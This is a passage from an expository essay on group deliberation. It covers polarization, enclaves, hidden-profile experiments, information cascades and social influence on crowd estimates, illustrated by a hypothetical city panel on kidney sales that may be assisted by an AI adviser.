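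In the third round, when people decided alone again, they went back to roughly what they had done at first. The groups' choices had therefore shifted without changing their members' private preferences. This is why *Deliberation and Polarization*, a later account of the experiment, calls deliberation "a temporary depolarizing mechanism".

Jachimowicz and Puppe suspect that people were following a norm of fairness. Appeals to fairness were the most common type of argument in the chats. Some groups barely deliberated and accepted a first proposal that nobody could object to. Some selfish members also hid how much they had kept in the first round. A person may be happy to keep nine points in private but reluctant to propose it to two strangers, even if those strangers have secretly done the same. Immigration policy and punitive damages have no equivalent of an even split, so groups discussing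 them may have no similar point to settle on.

The study has other limitations. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 24, and they talked for only about five minutes. Jachimowicz and Puppe raised the fair amount from five points to six after seeing the first decisions, which changed who counted as selfish, fair or generous. Their tests comparing the rounds also counted each person separately, but the 48 selfish people sat in only 16 groups, so the evidence is weaker than 48 independent decisions would be. Jachimowicz (2025), in *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups*, extended the design to groups of five, where the mix of members again shaped the outcome.

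### The case for enclaves

Sunstein treats agreement within a group as a danger, but other scholars think enclaves can be useful when some people have less power than others. In 1994 the political theorist Jane Mansbridge called for "enclaves of protected discourse and action" as part of a just society. Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond argued in 2009 that public forums should include separate discussions among disempowered people.

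The argument is that some people may hold back in mixed groups. Suppose eight of the fifty members of the kidney panel are poor enough that they might sell a kidney. Their experience matters a great deal, but they may not want to describe their debts in front of a surgeon and two lawyers. If the eight first meet alone for a morning, they can find out which worries they share and work out how to explain them before taking them to the full panel. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, in *Talking with like-minded people*, similarly describe enclaves as protected spaces where people who are less equipped for political disagreement may find it easier to take part.

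Sunstein's own observations support part of this argument. In Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), he notes that people with a minority position often silence themselves in deliberating groups or carry too little weight. He also says that enclaves breed polarization "sometimes for better and sometimes for worse", and gives the civil rights movement as an example of the better kind.

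There is less evidence for the benefits of enclaves than for the argument behind them. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond relied on a case study of a forum for disempowered people, whose members learned about the subject and considered a range of views without polarizing. A case study can show that an enclave can avoid polarization, but not how often enclaves do. In the Turku experiment, people in like-minded groups learned as much as people in mixed ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But agreement did not appear to make people more talkative, since the like-minded groups averaged 50.7 contributions to the discussion and the mixed groups 70.8. The Turku researchers grouped people by opinion rather than disadvantage, so their results may not apply to people who would be intimidated in a mixed group.

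An enclave based on social position may also contain plenty of disagreement. Of the eight poorer panel members, three might want the right to sell a kidney and five might fear that creditors would pressure them to sell one. Because they don't start out leaning the same way, Sunstein's law makes no clear prediction about where they will end up. The risk of polarization is higher if all eight already oppose sales, and higher still if they never rejoin the other forty-two.

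### When is polarization likely?

Polarization is most likely when people who already lean the same way talk freely, with no briefing on the other side's arguments and no one assigned to ask for them. The Finnish language experiments are the strongest evidence for this, because groups were randomly assigned to talk with or without rules and a moderator. The Colorado groups, which had neither, fit this pattern.

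Two other conditions probably matter, although the evidence comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways. A sense of shared identity should increase polarization. The Colorado participants talked to residents of their own city and could probably guess that they were among political allies, whereas the Turku researchers never told participants how they had formed the groups. A widely accepted norm, such as fair division, should pull a group toward the middle, at least while its members are watching each other.

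The kidney panel can still polarize, even though the city drew it at random and it resembles the population. Large panels usually do much of their talking in small groups, which can be lopsided by chance. Suppose 60% of the city's adults lean against kidney sales, and the organizers seat the panel at random at tables of eight. The chance that at least six people at a table lean the same way is about 37%. With six tables, two would typically be close to enclaves.

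A panel can also match the population in age, sex and income but not in opinion. In Turku, 121 of the 183 supporters of immigration on the invitation list turned up, but only 86 of the 183 opponents did, and the opponents who stayed away had stronger views than those who came. If this happened to only one of the city's two kidney panels, the difference in who attended could produce a gap between the panels that the AI adviser didn't cause.

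On some questions, nearly everyone in a society leans the same way, so an accurate sample of that society is a like-minded group. Sunstein imagines a deliberating body that includes every citizen. It would avoid the distortion that comes from hearing only a few people's arguments, but its members could still discuss only arguments that at least one of them already knew, and they might repeat weak ones often while hardly mentioning the good ones.

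## Why do groups overlook what only one member knows?

If the persuasive-arguments account is right, a thorough discussion should change a group's mind when the arguments its members don't yet share favour the other side. Psychologists test this with hidden profiles.

Suppose three members of the kidney panel are comparing two proposals for getting more kidneys to patients. Proposal A has six points in its favour and proposal B has four, all equally important. All three members know every point for B, but each knows only two of the points for A.

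| | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member 2 | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member 3 | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | six | four |

Each member counts two points for A and four for B and so prefers B, although the pooled count favours A by six to four. They would vote unanimously for the worse proposal. Discussion could correct this, but once B's four points have been mentioned, the members must hear at least five of A's six before A is ahead.

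### How often do groups find the answer?

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In 18 groups, every student read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Together, the four students in each group had still read everything, and they knew that other members might have information they lacked, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

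In the version that favoured candidate B, the share of students who privately preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. When information was divided, students also remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion, most of which they had all read beforehand, but no more of the bad points, which other group members could have told them. Stasser and Titus connect this with group polarization. A group can move further toward the side it already favours even when the unshared arguments oppose that side, because members tend not to mention those arguments.

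Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their result: groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is common in such analyses, a group that would succeed 80% of the time with full information (odds of 4 to 1) would succeed 33% of the time with a hidden profile (odds of 1 to 2).

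Recent experiments with online chat have produced similar success rates. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose between candidates for a faculty job, and in 15 of the 46 unassisted groups (32.6%) all three members picked the best one. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event, and 31% of the 70 unassisted groups chose the best city. Paying people to get it right doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave every characteristic of the candidates a rating and paid people for finding the best one, yet their groups did worse than they would have by guessing.

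Groups do worse than guessing in these experiments because the experimenters distribute the facts to mislead every member. Stasser and Titus describe four ways to spread seven arguments for one option and four for another over three people. In three of them, everyone should prefer the better option before discussion, so a simple vote would choose it. The experiments concentrate on the fourth and don't measure how often real committees face it, so we can't infer from their success rates how often ordinary groups go wrong.

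### Shared facts have more chances to come up

Groups can lose unshared information even if nobody is biased. If each person who knows a point has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the probability that someone mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.3. A point that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, and a point that all three know comes up 66% of the time. In the example above, the members would hear an average of 2.6 of B's four points and 1.8 of A's six, so B would usually seem better. The figure for A is close to the result of the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, where the best candidate had six attributes that only one member knew and unassisted groups disclosed an average of 1.7 of them.

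The imbalance can be much larger on a panel of fifty, where each member has less time to speak. If p falls to 0.05, a point that everyone knows still has a 92% chance of coming up, but a point that only one person knows has a 5% chance. Longer meetings may not make up for this. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups in hidden-profile studies talked longer but spent a greater proportion of the discussion on shared information.

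In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) gave groups of three information about two professors and asked which had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Members had already taken the shared facts into account when they formed their first opinions, so hearing those facts again gave them no new reason to choose either professor.

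### Members defend their first preference

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested people working alone. Each person read a list of facts about three candidates for a professorship, which made the wrong candidate look best, and stated a preference. They then received two more lists, which gave them everything a group could have told them. Only 25% chose the best candidate, compared with 78% of people who received all three lists at once and made no early choice, and 87% of people who had a single complete list from the start.

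This is probably because people examine a fact more critically when it contradicts what they already think, so they find more flaws in it even if they aren't trying to protect their opinion. The experiment was small, with 15 to 18 people in each of these conditions. It didn't fully isolate the effect of the early choice, because the people who did badly also read one list before the others, and the researchers had labelled that list "Your information", which may have made it seem more trustworthy.

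If the 25% is about right, a group of three could fail even after its members shared every fact. Under majority rule, at least two members would have to recognize the best candidate, which would happen in 16% of groups (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³). If one member who did could always persuade the other two, 58% of groups would succeed (1 − 0.75³). In practice, one of the 15 groups that discussed the same lists chose the best candidate.

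Researchers who measure whether a group polarizes have to ask its members for their views before they talk, and asking may make those views harder to change. People in Deliberative Polls do change their minds after such a survey, so the effect can't be overwhelming. Marking a position on a private scale may also commit a person less than naming a favourite candidate.

### Repeated facts carry more weight

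When one member mentions a shared fact, others can confirm it, which makes it seem better supported. But repetition can influence people even when it confirms nothing. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people listen alone to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. The recording repeated B's good points and D's bad points, so listeners heard good points about B seven times and bad points three times, and good points about D six times and bad points four times.

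On a scale from 0 to 100, people who rated the applicants without the repetitions gave D an average of 60 and B 46. Listeners who heard the repetitions gave D 55 and B 56. Another group was explicitly warned to ignore repetitions and gave D 55 and B 60. In a second experiment, repetition biased the ratings even when the same speaker repeated a point, which adds no independent support. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that people learn from every repetition and can't easily undo what they have learned.

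Faulmüller and colleagues' findings suggest that repetition matters less when people read the facts. The shared facts appeared on all three of their lists, yet 78% of the people who made no early choice found the best candidate. In another of their experiments, participants who initially preferred candidate C read the transcript of an imaginary discussion in which the facts that other members confirmed favoured candidate B. Only 19% switched to B, while 58% stayed with C. People in a meeting may be more easily misled because they have to rely on memory, as Fiedler and colleagues' listeners did, and can't go back over a list and notice that a point appears three times.

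### Some members keep quiet

People sometimes choose not to say what they know. In an experiment reported in *Keeping up appearances*, people who identified little with their group withheld an average of 0.77 important facts that only they knew, compared with 0.45 for people who identified with it. Both sets of people contributed about the same number of important facts that everyone knew, so their colleagues might not have noticed that anyone was holding back.

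This is only indirect evidence about people with low status. A cleaner who sits on the kidney panel with a surgeon may care a great deal about the panel but stay silent for fear of looking ignorant. Silence is common in any case. All five members contributed a new fact in only 39% of the unassisted groups in the study by Alsobay and colleagues. Some members who contributed none may have seen a faster typist mention their facts first, or may have run out of time in the ten-minute discussion.

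Dissenters who do speak may fail to persuade their group. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members who agreed and one who didn't, and the lone member's candidate never won. All seven groups that chose candidate A despite the divided information had, by chance, at least two members who favoured A before the discussion. The results don't show whether lone dissenters kept their reasons to themselves or gave them and failed to persuade anyone.

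People may be more willing to share information with those they already know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when important clues were not given to everyone. The strangers tended to combine their existing opinions, while the other groups pooled their information. This may matter for randomly selected citizens' panels, which consist almost entirely of strangers.

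### Why is it not enough to get the facts said?

Alsobay and colleagues recorded which facts each group mentioned and worked out which city the group would have chosen if it had added up the good points and subtracted the bad ones. By this measure, 60% of the unassisted groups mentioned enough to choose the best city, but only 31% of all unassisted groups chose it, so at least 29% mentioned enough and still chose another city. The choices also followed the facts about the most obvious city more closely than the facts about the best one, as expected if members used the discussion to check their first preference.

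A procedure can get groups to discuss more information without improving their decisions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups discussed more shared and unshared information when they followed an advocacy procedure than when they talked freely, but according to Faulmüller and colleagues, the groups' decisions didn't improve. AI facilitators have had mixed results. Groups made better decisions in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, but in Alsobay and colleagues' they shared more facts without making better decisions.

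Discounting what one person says always hurts the group in these experiments because every fact is true. Outside the laboratory, it can be sensible. If a panel member reports that a broker cheated her cousin out of the payment for a kidney, the others can't check the story, and she may have misunderstood it. When three people know a fact independently, they at least weakly corroborate it. The mistake is to discount a report further because it is inconvenient, but someone watching the discussion would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution.

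### Does the result carry over to moral questions?

The participants in these experiments chose candidates, cities and flatmates, and the researchers had decided which choice was best. By "best", Stasser and Titus mean only that most of the group's combined information supports the candidate, and they don't claim that choosing him is correct. His good points counted as good because other students had rated them as desirable. Even among students who read all the information, a third initially preferred someone else. People who have the same information about kidney sales would probably disagree more than that.

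The simplest cause should still apply, because it depends only on how many people know something. Suppose one panel member spent six years on dialysis, another works as a debt collector, and a third has thought of an objection that nobody else has. The panel can miss what each of them knows as easily as point a1 in the table, and it can finish without realizing that it missed anything.

An experience is also harder to pass on than a fact about a candidate. After the dialysis patient describes the treatment, the others may still know much less about it than she does, and they may not know how much weight to give her account. An objection is easier to share because other members can assess it without trusting the person who raised it. Someone else might also think of it independently during two days of discussion. We should therefore expect groups to overlook experiences more often than objections,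 though none of these experiments tests this.

One moral consideration can also change the weight of others, so they don't add up like points for a candidate. Suppose a panel has six reasons to allow sales, and five of them assume that sellers choose freely. If the debt collector explains how lenders would pressure people to sell, that could weaken all five. Another panel might miss several minor points and lose nothing. The 6–4 count therefore doesn't measure how serious an omission is.

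Moral discussion may have another disadvantage, since groups may overlook less if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment on this idea in which students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, while others believed they could only make a judgment. If the idea is right, a panel that regards kidney sales as a matter of opinion may stop looking for missing considerations sooner than one that expects to find an answer.

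When the right answer isn't known, researchers can't score a panel's conclusion, but they can look for signs of lost information. Stasser and Titus suggest using groups whose members all have the full information as a standard for groups whose members each have only part of it. For kidney sales, the city could privately ask members of the unassisted panel, before they deliberate, for any experiences or objections they think relevant, then give the whole collection to a third panel of similar people before it deliberates. If, across enough pairs of panels, the third kind ended near 0.45 and the unassisted kind near 0.25, something in the collection must have mattered to people but been left unsaid or discounted in the unassisted discussions. The third panel's conclusion could still be wrong, since its members would also talk to each other, and whoever compiled the collection might have made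 some contributions sound more convincing than others.

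## How can a few early opinions carry a whole group?

A panel can fail to use what its members know if they speak in turn and state only their conclusions, even when everyone speaks and nobody hides anything. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even among perfectly rational people who don't care about fitting in.

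### One speaker at a time

Suppose the kidney panel starts with a factual question, whether legal sales would increase the number of transplants. The true answer is yes, but the members don't know that, and at first they consider yes and no equally likely. Each member has a private hunch, based on their own reading and experience, that is right with probability p = 0.7. The hunches are independent. The members speak in turn, and each says only "yes" or "no".

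Ana speaks first. She has only her hunch to go on, so everyone can infer it from her answer. Suppose she says yes. If Ben's hunch is also yes, he agrees with her. If his hunch is no, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Cora speaks third. If Ana and Ben have disagreed, their answers cancel out and she has only her own hunch to go on, as Ana did. But if both have said yes, Cora should say yes even if her own hunch is no. Her hunch cancels out Ana's, which leaves Ben's answer. Ben might have tossed a coin, so his yes is weak evidence, but it still makes yes more likely to be right, with a probability of 57%.

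Dan then hears three people say yes. He knows that Cora would have said yes whatever her hunch was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He has the same evidence she had and says yes too, as does everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, in which people's choices no longer depend on their private information. By the time the fiftieth member speaks, 49 people have said yes, and their answers together contain no more information than Ana's and Ben's alone.

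A cascade can begin just as easily on the wrong answer. After the first two speakers, the probabilities are:

- both are right: p(1 + p)/2, or 0.595
- both are wrong: (2 − p)(1 − p)/2, or 0.195
- they disagree: p(1 − p), or 0.21

If they disagree, the next two speakers start afresh with the same probabilities. The chance that this goes on for ten speakers without a cascade is only 0.21⁵, or 0.04%. In the long run, the chance of a wrong cascade is

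(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%, when p is 0.7. The panel of fifty is therefore right about 75% of the time, hardly better than Ana alone at 70%. If the members wrote down their hunches before anyone spoke, a majority vote of just three of them would be right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 would be right 98% of the time.

| Accuracy of each hunch (p) | One person is wrong | A cascade is wrong | A majority of 25 independent hunches is wrong |
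|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A better-informed first speaker can make the panel less accurate. If Ana is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Ben and everyone after him should defer to her whenever they disagree with her, so the panel is right 71% of the time. If Ana is right only 69% of the time, Ben should trust his own hunch over hers. Later speakers then learn from both of them, and the panel is right about 80% of the time.

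A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. Suppose the panel has settled on yes, and a member reads out a study that points to no and is about as reliable as one person's hunch. The next person whose hunch is no should now say so, however many people have already said yes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how such public evidence changes the chance of ending in the correct cascade for a sequence of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. The chance was 81% with no public evidence, 86% with one public signal on average and 98% with ten.

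An AI adviser could supply that kind of evidence. If it breaks a cascade with one accurate fact, the assisted panel may end up far from the unassisted one, so a small amount of influence can produce a large gap. A misleading fact could break a correct cascade in the same way.

### What if people explain themselves?

Members of a real panel can also explain why they answered yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see all the earlier signals as well as the choices. There, even someone who goes along with the majority adds evidence that later members can use, and a long enough run of contrary signals will change the group's choice. A panel whose members always reported their evidence would therefore not get stuck. But groups often fail to mention what only one member knows, and a member who says "I agree with Ana" reveals very little about their own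 evidence.

A panel that discusses positions on a scale should also be less prone to cascades than one that keeps taking a show of hands. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by In Ho Lee that groups generally converge on the correct choice when people can choose from a continuous range. Someone who moves from 0.70 to 0.62 on the kidney scale shows that they had some evidence against sales, which a "yes" would have hidden.

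The model also assumes that everyone is looking for the same answer. Ben has less reason to follow Ana on whether selling a kidney is wrong if he thinks her values differ from his. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, note that people will not spread their fears to each other if their preconceptions differ so much that they treat each other's judgments as irrelevant. However, many people treat the moral judgment of someone they respect as evidence, so the model may apply to their moral judgments too.

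### Do people follow as readily as the model predicts?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held one light ball and two dark ones. They picked an urn at random without telling the participants which. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, then publicly predicted which urn it was, and earned money for a correct prediction. When the early predictions agreed, later participants usually followed them, even if their own ball was evidence for the other urn, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

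People nevertheless follow others less readily than they would in the model. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind. When participants would have done better to ignore their own signal and follow others, most did not. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

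Cora's odds were about 1.3 to 1, so an average participant in her place would have said no. Saying no would have made her slightly more likely to be wrong, but Dan would have learned her hunch. Stubborn people therefore help the group, and cascades among them should start later and rest on more information than the model predicts.

The size of this bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the experimental data instead of using the true values, which the participants knew. They repeated the analysis with the true values on 30,683 decisions, most of which Weizsäcker had also analyzed. When participants should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid.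 Participants still did much better when their own signal was the better guide, making the best choice 92% of the time.

Both analyses find that people give too much weight to their own information, so the model's 25% should not be read as a forecast for real groups. Participants in the laboratory also knew exactly how reliable everyone's signal was, while members of a panel have to guess and may overestimate how reliable a confident surgeon is.

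### Going along without agreeing

People in an informational cascade believe what they say. In a reputational cascade, they go along with the apparent majority to win approval or avoid disapproval, and may privately disagree. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish the two by whether people want to know what most others believe, in order to learn the truth, or what others will think of them if they don't endorse the dominant view.

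Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near a chemical waste dump, which became a national scandal in 1978. An official who knew of data that cast doubt on the danger might still have endorsed an alarming report, which Kuran and Sunstein call knowledge falsification. An official who thought it ludicrous to relocate the residents might have pretended to approve, which they call preference falsification. Some people do this only to avoid a long argument, because only the few who disagree have to justify themselves. Others do it before anyone has put pressure on them, in case the popular view hardens later.

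Small differences between people can determine how far a reputational cascade goes. Suppose seven of the eight members of the kidney panel privately favour a trial of legal sales, and the eighth speaks against it. One of the seven will publicly oppose the trial once one person has, another once two have, another once three have, and so on up to seven. All eight end up publicly opposing a trial that seven of them want. Now replace the member who gives way after one objection with someone who also privately favours the trial but gives way only after two. Nobody joins the first objector, and the panel favours the trial seven to one.

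A private questionnaire would, at least at first, reveal the mismatch between people's public and private views. Similarly, the selfish participants in Jachimowicz and Puppe's experiment showed what they still wanted when they decided alone again. But Kuran and Sunstein argue that hidden doubts may not last long. They imagine a sceptical resident of Love Canal who can at first share her doubts with neighbours. As her neighbours fall silent and the newspapers stop printing sceptical articles, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she may come to hold the view that she would once only have pretended to hold.

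Most real cascades combine informational and reputational motives, according to Kuran and Sunstein. The two kinds of cascade usually look the same from outside but respond differently to new evidence. A fact that breaks an informational cascade may have no effect on a reputational one, because the members already had doubts and were keeping quiet to protect their reputations. If a panel ignores a good counterargument from an AI adviser, the members may have found it weak, or nobody may have wanted to be the first to agree with it.

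### Does influence make a crowd less accurate?

The average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This is called the wisdom of crowds. Because of cascades, we might expect people who see each other's answers to lose this benefit, but experiments on numerical estimates have given mixed results.

Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions and let some of them revise their answers after seeing either the average or all of the other answers. The estimates became more alike, but their average did not become more accurate. The truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so the group's answers would have given an outsider a worse idea of where it lay. People also became more confident without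 good reason.

Suppose the true number is 100 and five people guess 60, 80, 110, 150 and 200, an average of 120. After seeing each other's answers, they guess 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130. The average is still 120, but the true number is now outside the range of guesses, and the close agreement makes 120 look reliable. Yet the members' average error has fallen from 44 to 20, so the harm comes from treating the agreement as new evidence rather than from the fall in diversity itself.

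Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence can also improve the average estimate. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and randomly assigned them to a decentralized network (where everyone had the same number of connections), a centralized network (where one member influenced everybody) or a control condition. Estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones.

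The five guesses show how both results could arise. If the person who said 200 is unsure and moves to the group's average of 120, while the others keep their guesses, the new average is 104. So influence helps if the people who are furthest off are also the most willing to change their minds. But in a centralized group, the result depends heavily on who is at the centre. If the other four see only the guess of 200 and each move halfway toward it, the average rises to 160. If the person who guessed 110 is at the centre instead, the same movement lowers the average to 115.

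Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people to explain the conflicting results. They found that whether influence helped depended on the combination of how centralized the network was and how people's first estimates were distributed, so the network's shape alone could not predict it. For example, if most people are wrong in the same direction, a randomly chosen central member may sometimes pull the group closer to the truth than its own average would.

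In these experiments, participants estimated numbers that had a correct value, and they exchanged estimates without arguing. The results still suggest looking for a central source of influence in a panel, because its errors can spread to everybody. One forceful nurse can be that source in an unassisted panel, and in an assisted one it could be an AI adviser that all fifty members consult.

### Would the same group reach the same conclusion twice?

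A city can hold its panel only once, so nobody can see where the same people might have ended up if someone else had spoken first. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same process several times from the same starting point. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

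The researchers randomly divided the people who could see download counts among eight "worlds". Every song began with zero downloads in each world, and people saw only their own world's counts. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar people, any large differences between them must have grown out of what the first visitors happened to choose.

A song's share of downloads differed more between the worlds than between random halves of the group that could not see download counts. Popular songs also became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose independently, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found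 that almost any other result was possible.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, which showed that false early counts can also sway a group. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so the least popular appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

The experiment is strong evidence that similar groups can diverge by chance when their members influence each other, but it doesn't show how far panels would diverge. Choosing a song is much easier than deciding the law on kidney sales, and the listeners could not talk to each other. Discussion might reduce the differences between groups, because a good argument can persuade people no matter who makes it. It might also increase them, because an early speaker can influence others in more ways than by adding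 one to a count.

The cascade model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the members of two identical panels, neither with an AI, answer the transplant question in turn, and each panel has a 25% chance of settling on the wrong answer. The chance that the panels settle on opposite answers is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. An observer who saw only the opposite answers might look for a difference between the panels, even though they are identical.

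The same reasoning applies to positions on a scale. The unassisted kidney panel ended at 0.25, but similar panels could have ended elsewhere. Suppose their final averages would have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the adviser has no effect. The difference between two panels would then have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21. If the averages follow a bell curve, about one pair in six would differ by 0.30 or more, as the city's two panels did. That is far more often than the earlier standard error of 0.06 would imply, and adding members would not remove the differences that come from their influence on each other.

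AI-assisted panels may reach more similar conclusions than unassisted panels if the same adviser gives each of them the same argument at the start. Their agreement would make the adviser's effect easier to measure, but it would not show that the panels were right, because a misleading argument could have led them all to the same mistake.

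## Is a move toward an extreme always an error?

The unassisted kidney panel moved from 0.40 to 0.25, further toward the side it already favoured. It is tempting to treat a shift like this as a sign that the discussion went wrong. Boston Review's *Polarization or Propaganda* describes the usual story, in which like-minded people gather and "end up boosting each others' confidence unreasonably". The word "unreasonably" needs an argument behind it, which might go like this:

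1. Discussion moved the panel toward an extreme.
2. The movement came from social pressure or from a skewed pool of arguments.
3. Movement with either cause takes people away from their full-consideration attitudes, the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection.
4. Therefore, the discussion led the panel into error.

Any of the argument's three premises can be false, so the city cannot assume that the whole shift of 0.15 is group error.

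### Did the discussion cause the shift?

Views can change without any discussion. In the Turku experiment, opponents of immigration who only filled in surveys became about half a point more favourable to it. If similar residents answered the kidney questionnaire twice without meeting, and their average fell from 0.40 to 0.35, discussion would have to account for only 0.10 of the panel's shift. Some of that 0.10 might only mean that members had become more candid, if they had understated their opposition on the first questionnaire.

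### Is a lopsided set of arguments a biased one?

A group's arguments may lean one way because the evidence does. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) explains that strong evidence for a true claim is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it. People who form a first opinion from a few arguments will then tend to lean the right way, and pooling their arguments should strengthen that lean.

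Suppose legal sales would harm the sellers, and each argument people come across has a 60% chance of pointing to that conclusion, independently of the others. Someone who knows three arguments will lean toward the correct conclusion 65% of the time. Five people who pool fifteen different arguments will do so 79% of the time. On average, groups like this would correctly become more opposed to sales as they talked.

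To show that the pool was misleading, the city would need to know how the arguments got into it. If nobody on the panel was waiting for a kidney, or if the poorer members kept quiet, the arguments were an unrepresentative sample, and pooling them may have strengthened a mistake.

Pooling also helps only if people contribute separate pieces of evidence. Three people who each have independent evidence favoring a claim by 2 to 1 can justifiably reach 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all three read the same newspaper article, they should stay at 2 to 1, because moving further would double-count the article.

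Repeated discussion can make this worse. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) models people who respond correctly to each other's opinions in the first round and then apply the same rule in every later round, ignoring what they have already learned from each other. Three people with independent evidence would correctly reach odds of 8 to 1 in the first round. In the second, each would treat the others' 8 to 1 as new evidence and reach odds of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1. Their confidence would rise from 89% to 99.8% although nobody had learned anything new. A panel that talks for two days could repeat this error many times.

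Double-counting is an error even when the group is on the right side, because its members are more confident than their evidence allows.

### Can a faulty process lead to a better view?

Suppose the panel's members moved to 0.25 purely to fit in, and that they would average 0.20 if they considered the question fully. The discussion reduced the gap between their average and that position from 0.20 to 0.05. The process was faulty because they gained no better reasons for their view, but their conclusion still improved. The argument for calling polarization an error relies on treating a fault in the process as evidence about the conclusion.

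A sound process can also make a group more extreme. Luskin and colleagues show this with two scenarios that differ in what shaped people's views before they met. In the first, influences such as living among like-minded neighbours, choosing agreeable news and social inequality have pulled views toward the ends of the scale. In the second, views have stayed near the middle, mainly because of inattention, ignorance and a lack of reflection.

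Weighing the merits can moderate views that the outside world has made too extreme, as may happen when residents have heard about organ sales only through stories of trafficking. It can also make views more extreme when ignorance has kept them too close to the middle. For example, residents may have marked 0.40 because they had never thought about the subject.

| | Views start too extreme | Views start too near the middle |
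|---|---|---|
| Average before discussion | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average after discussion | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Average on full consideration | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Polarization (P) | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Standard deviation before | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation on full consideration | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Homogenization (H) | +0.04 | −0.04 |

One group moderates and the other polarizes, but both improve by the same amount, moving from 0.20 to 0.12 away from their full-consideration average. Neither group reaches that average, which fits Luskin and colleagues' view that a few days of discussion are unlikely to undo the effects of a lifetime.

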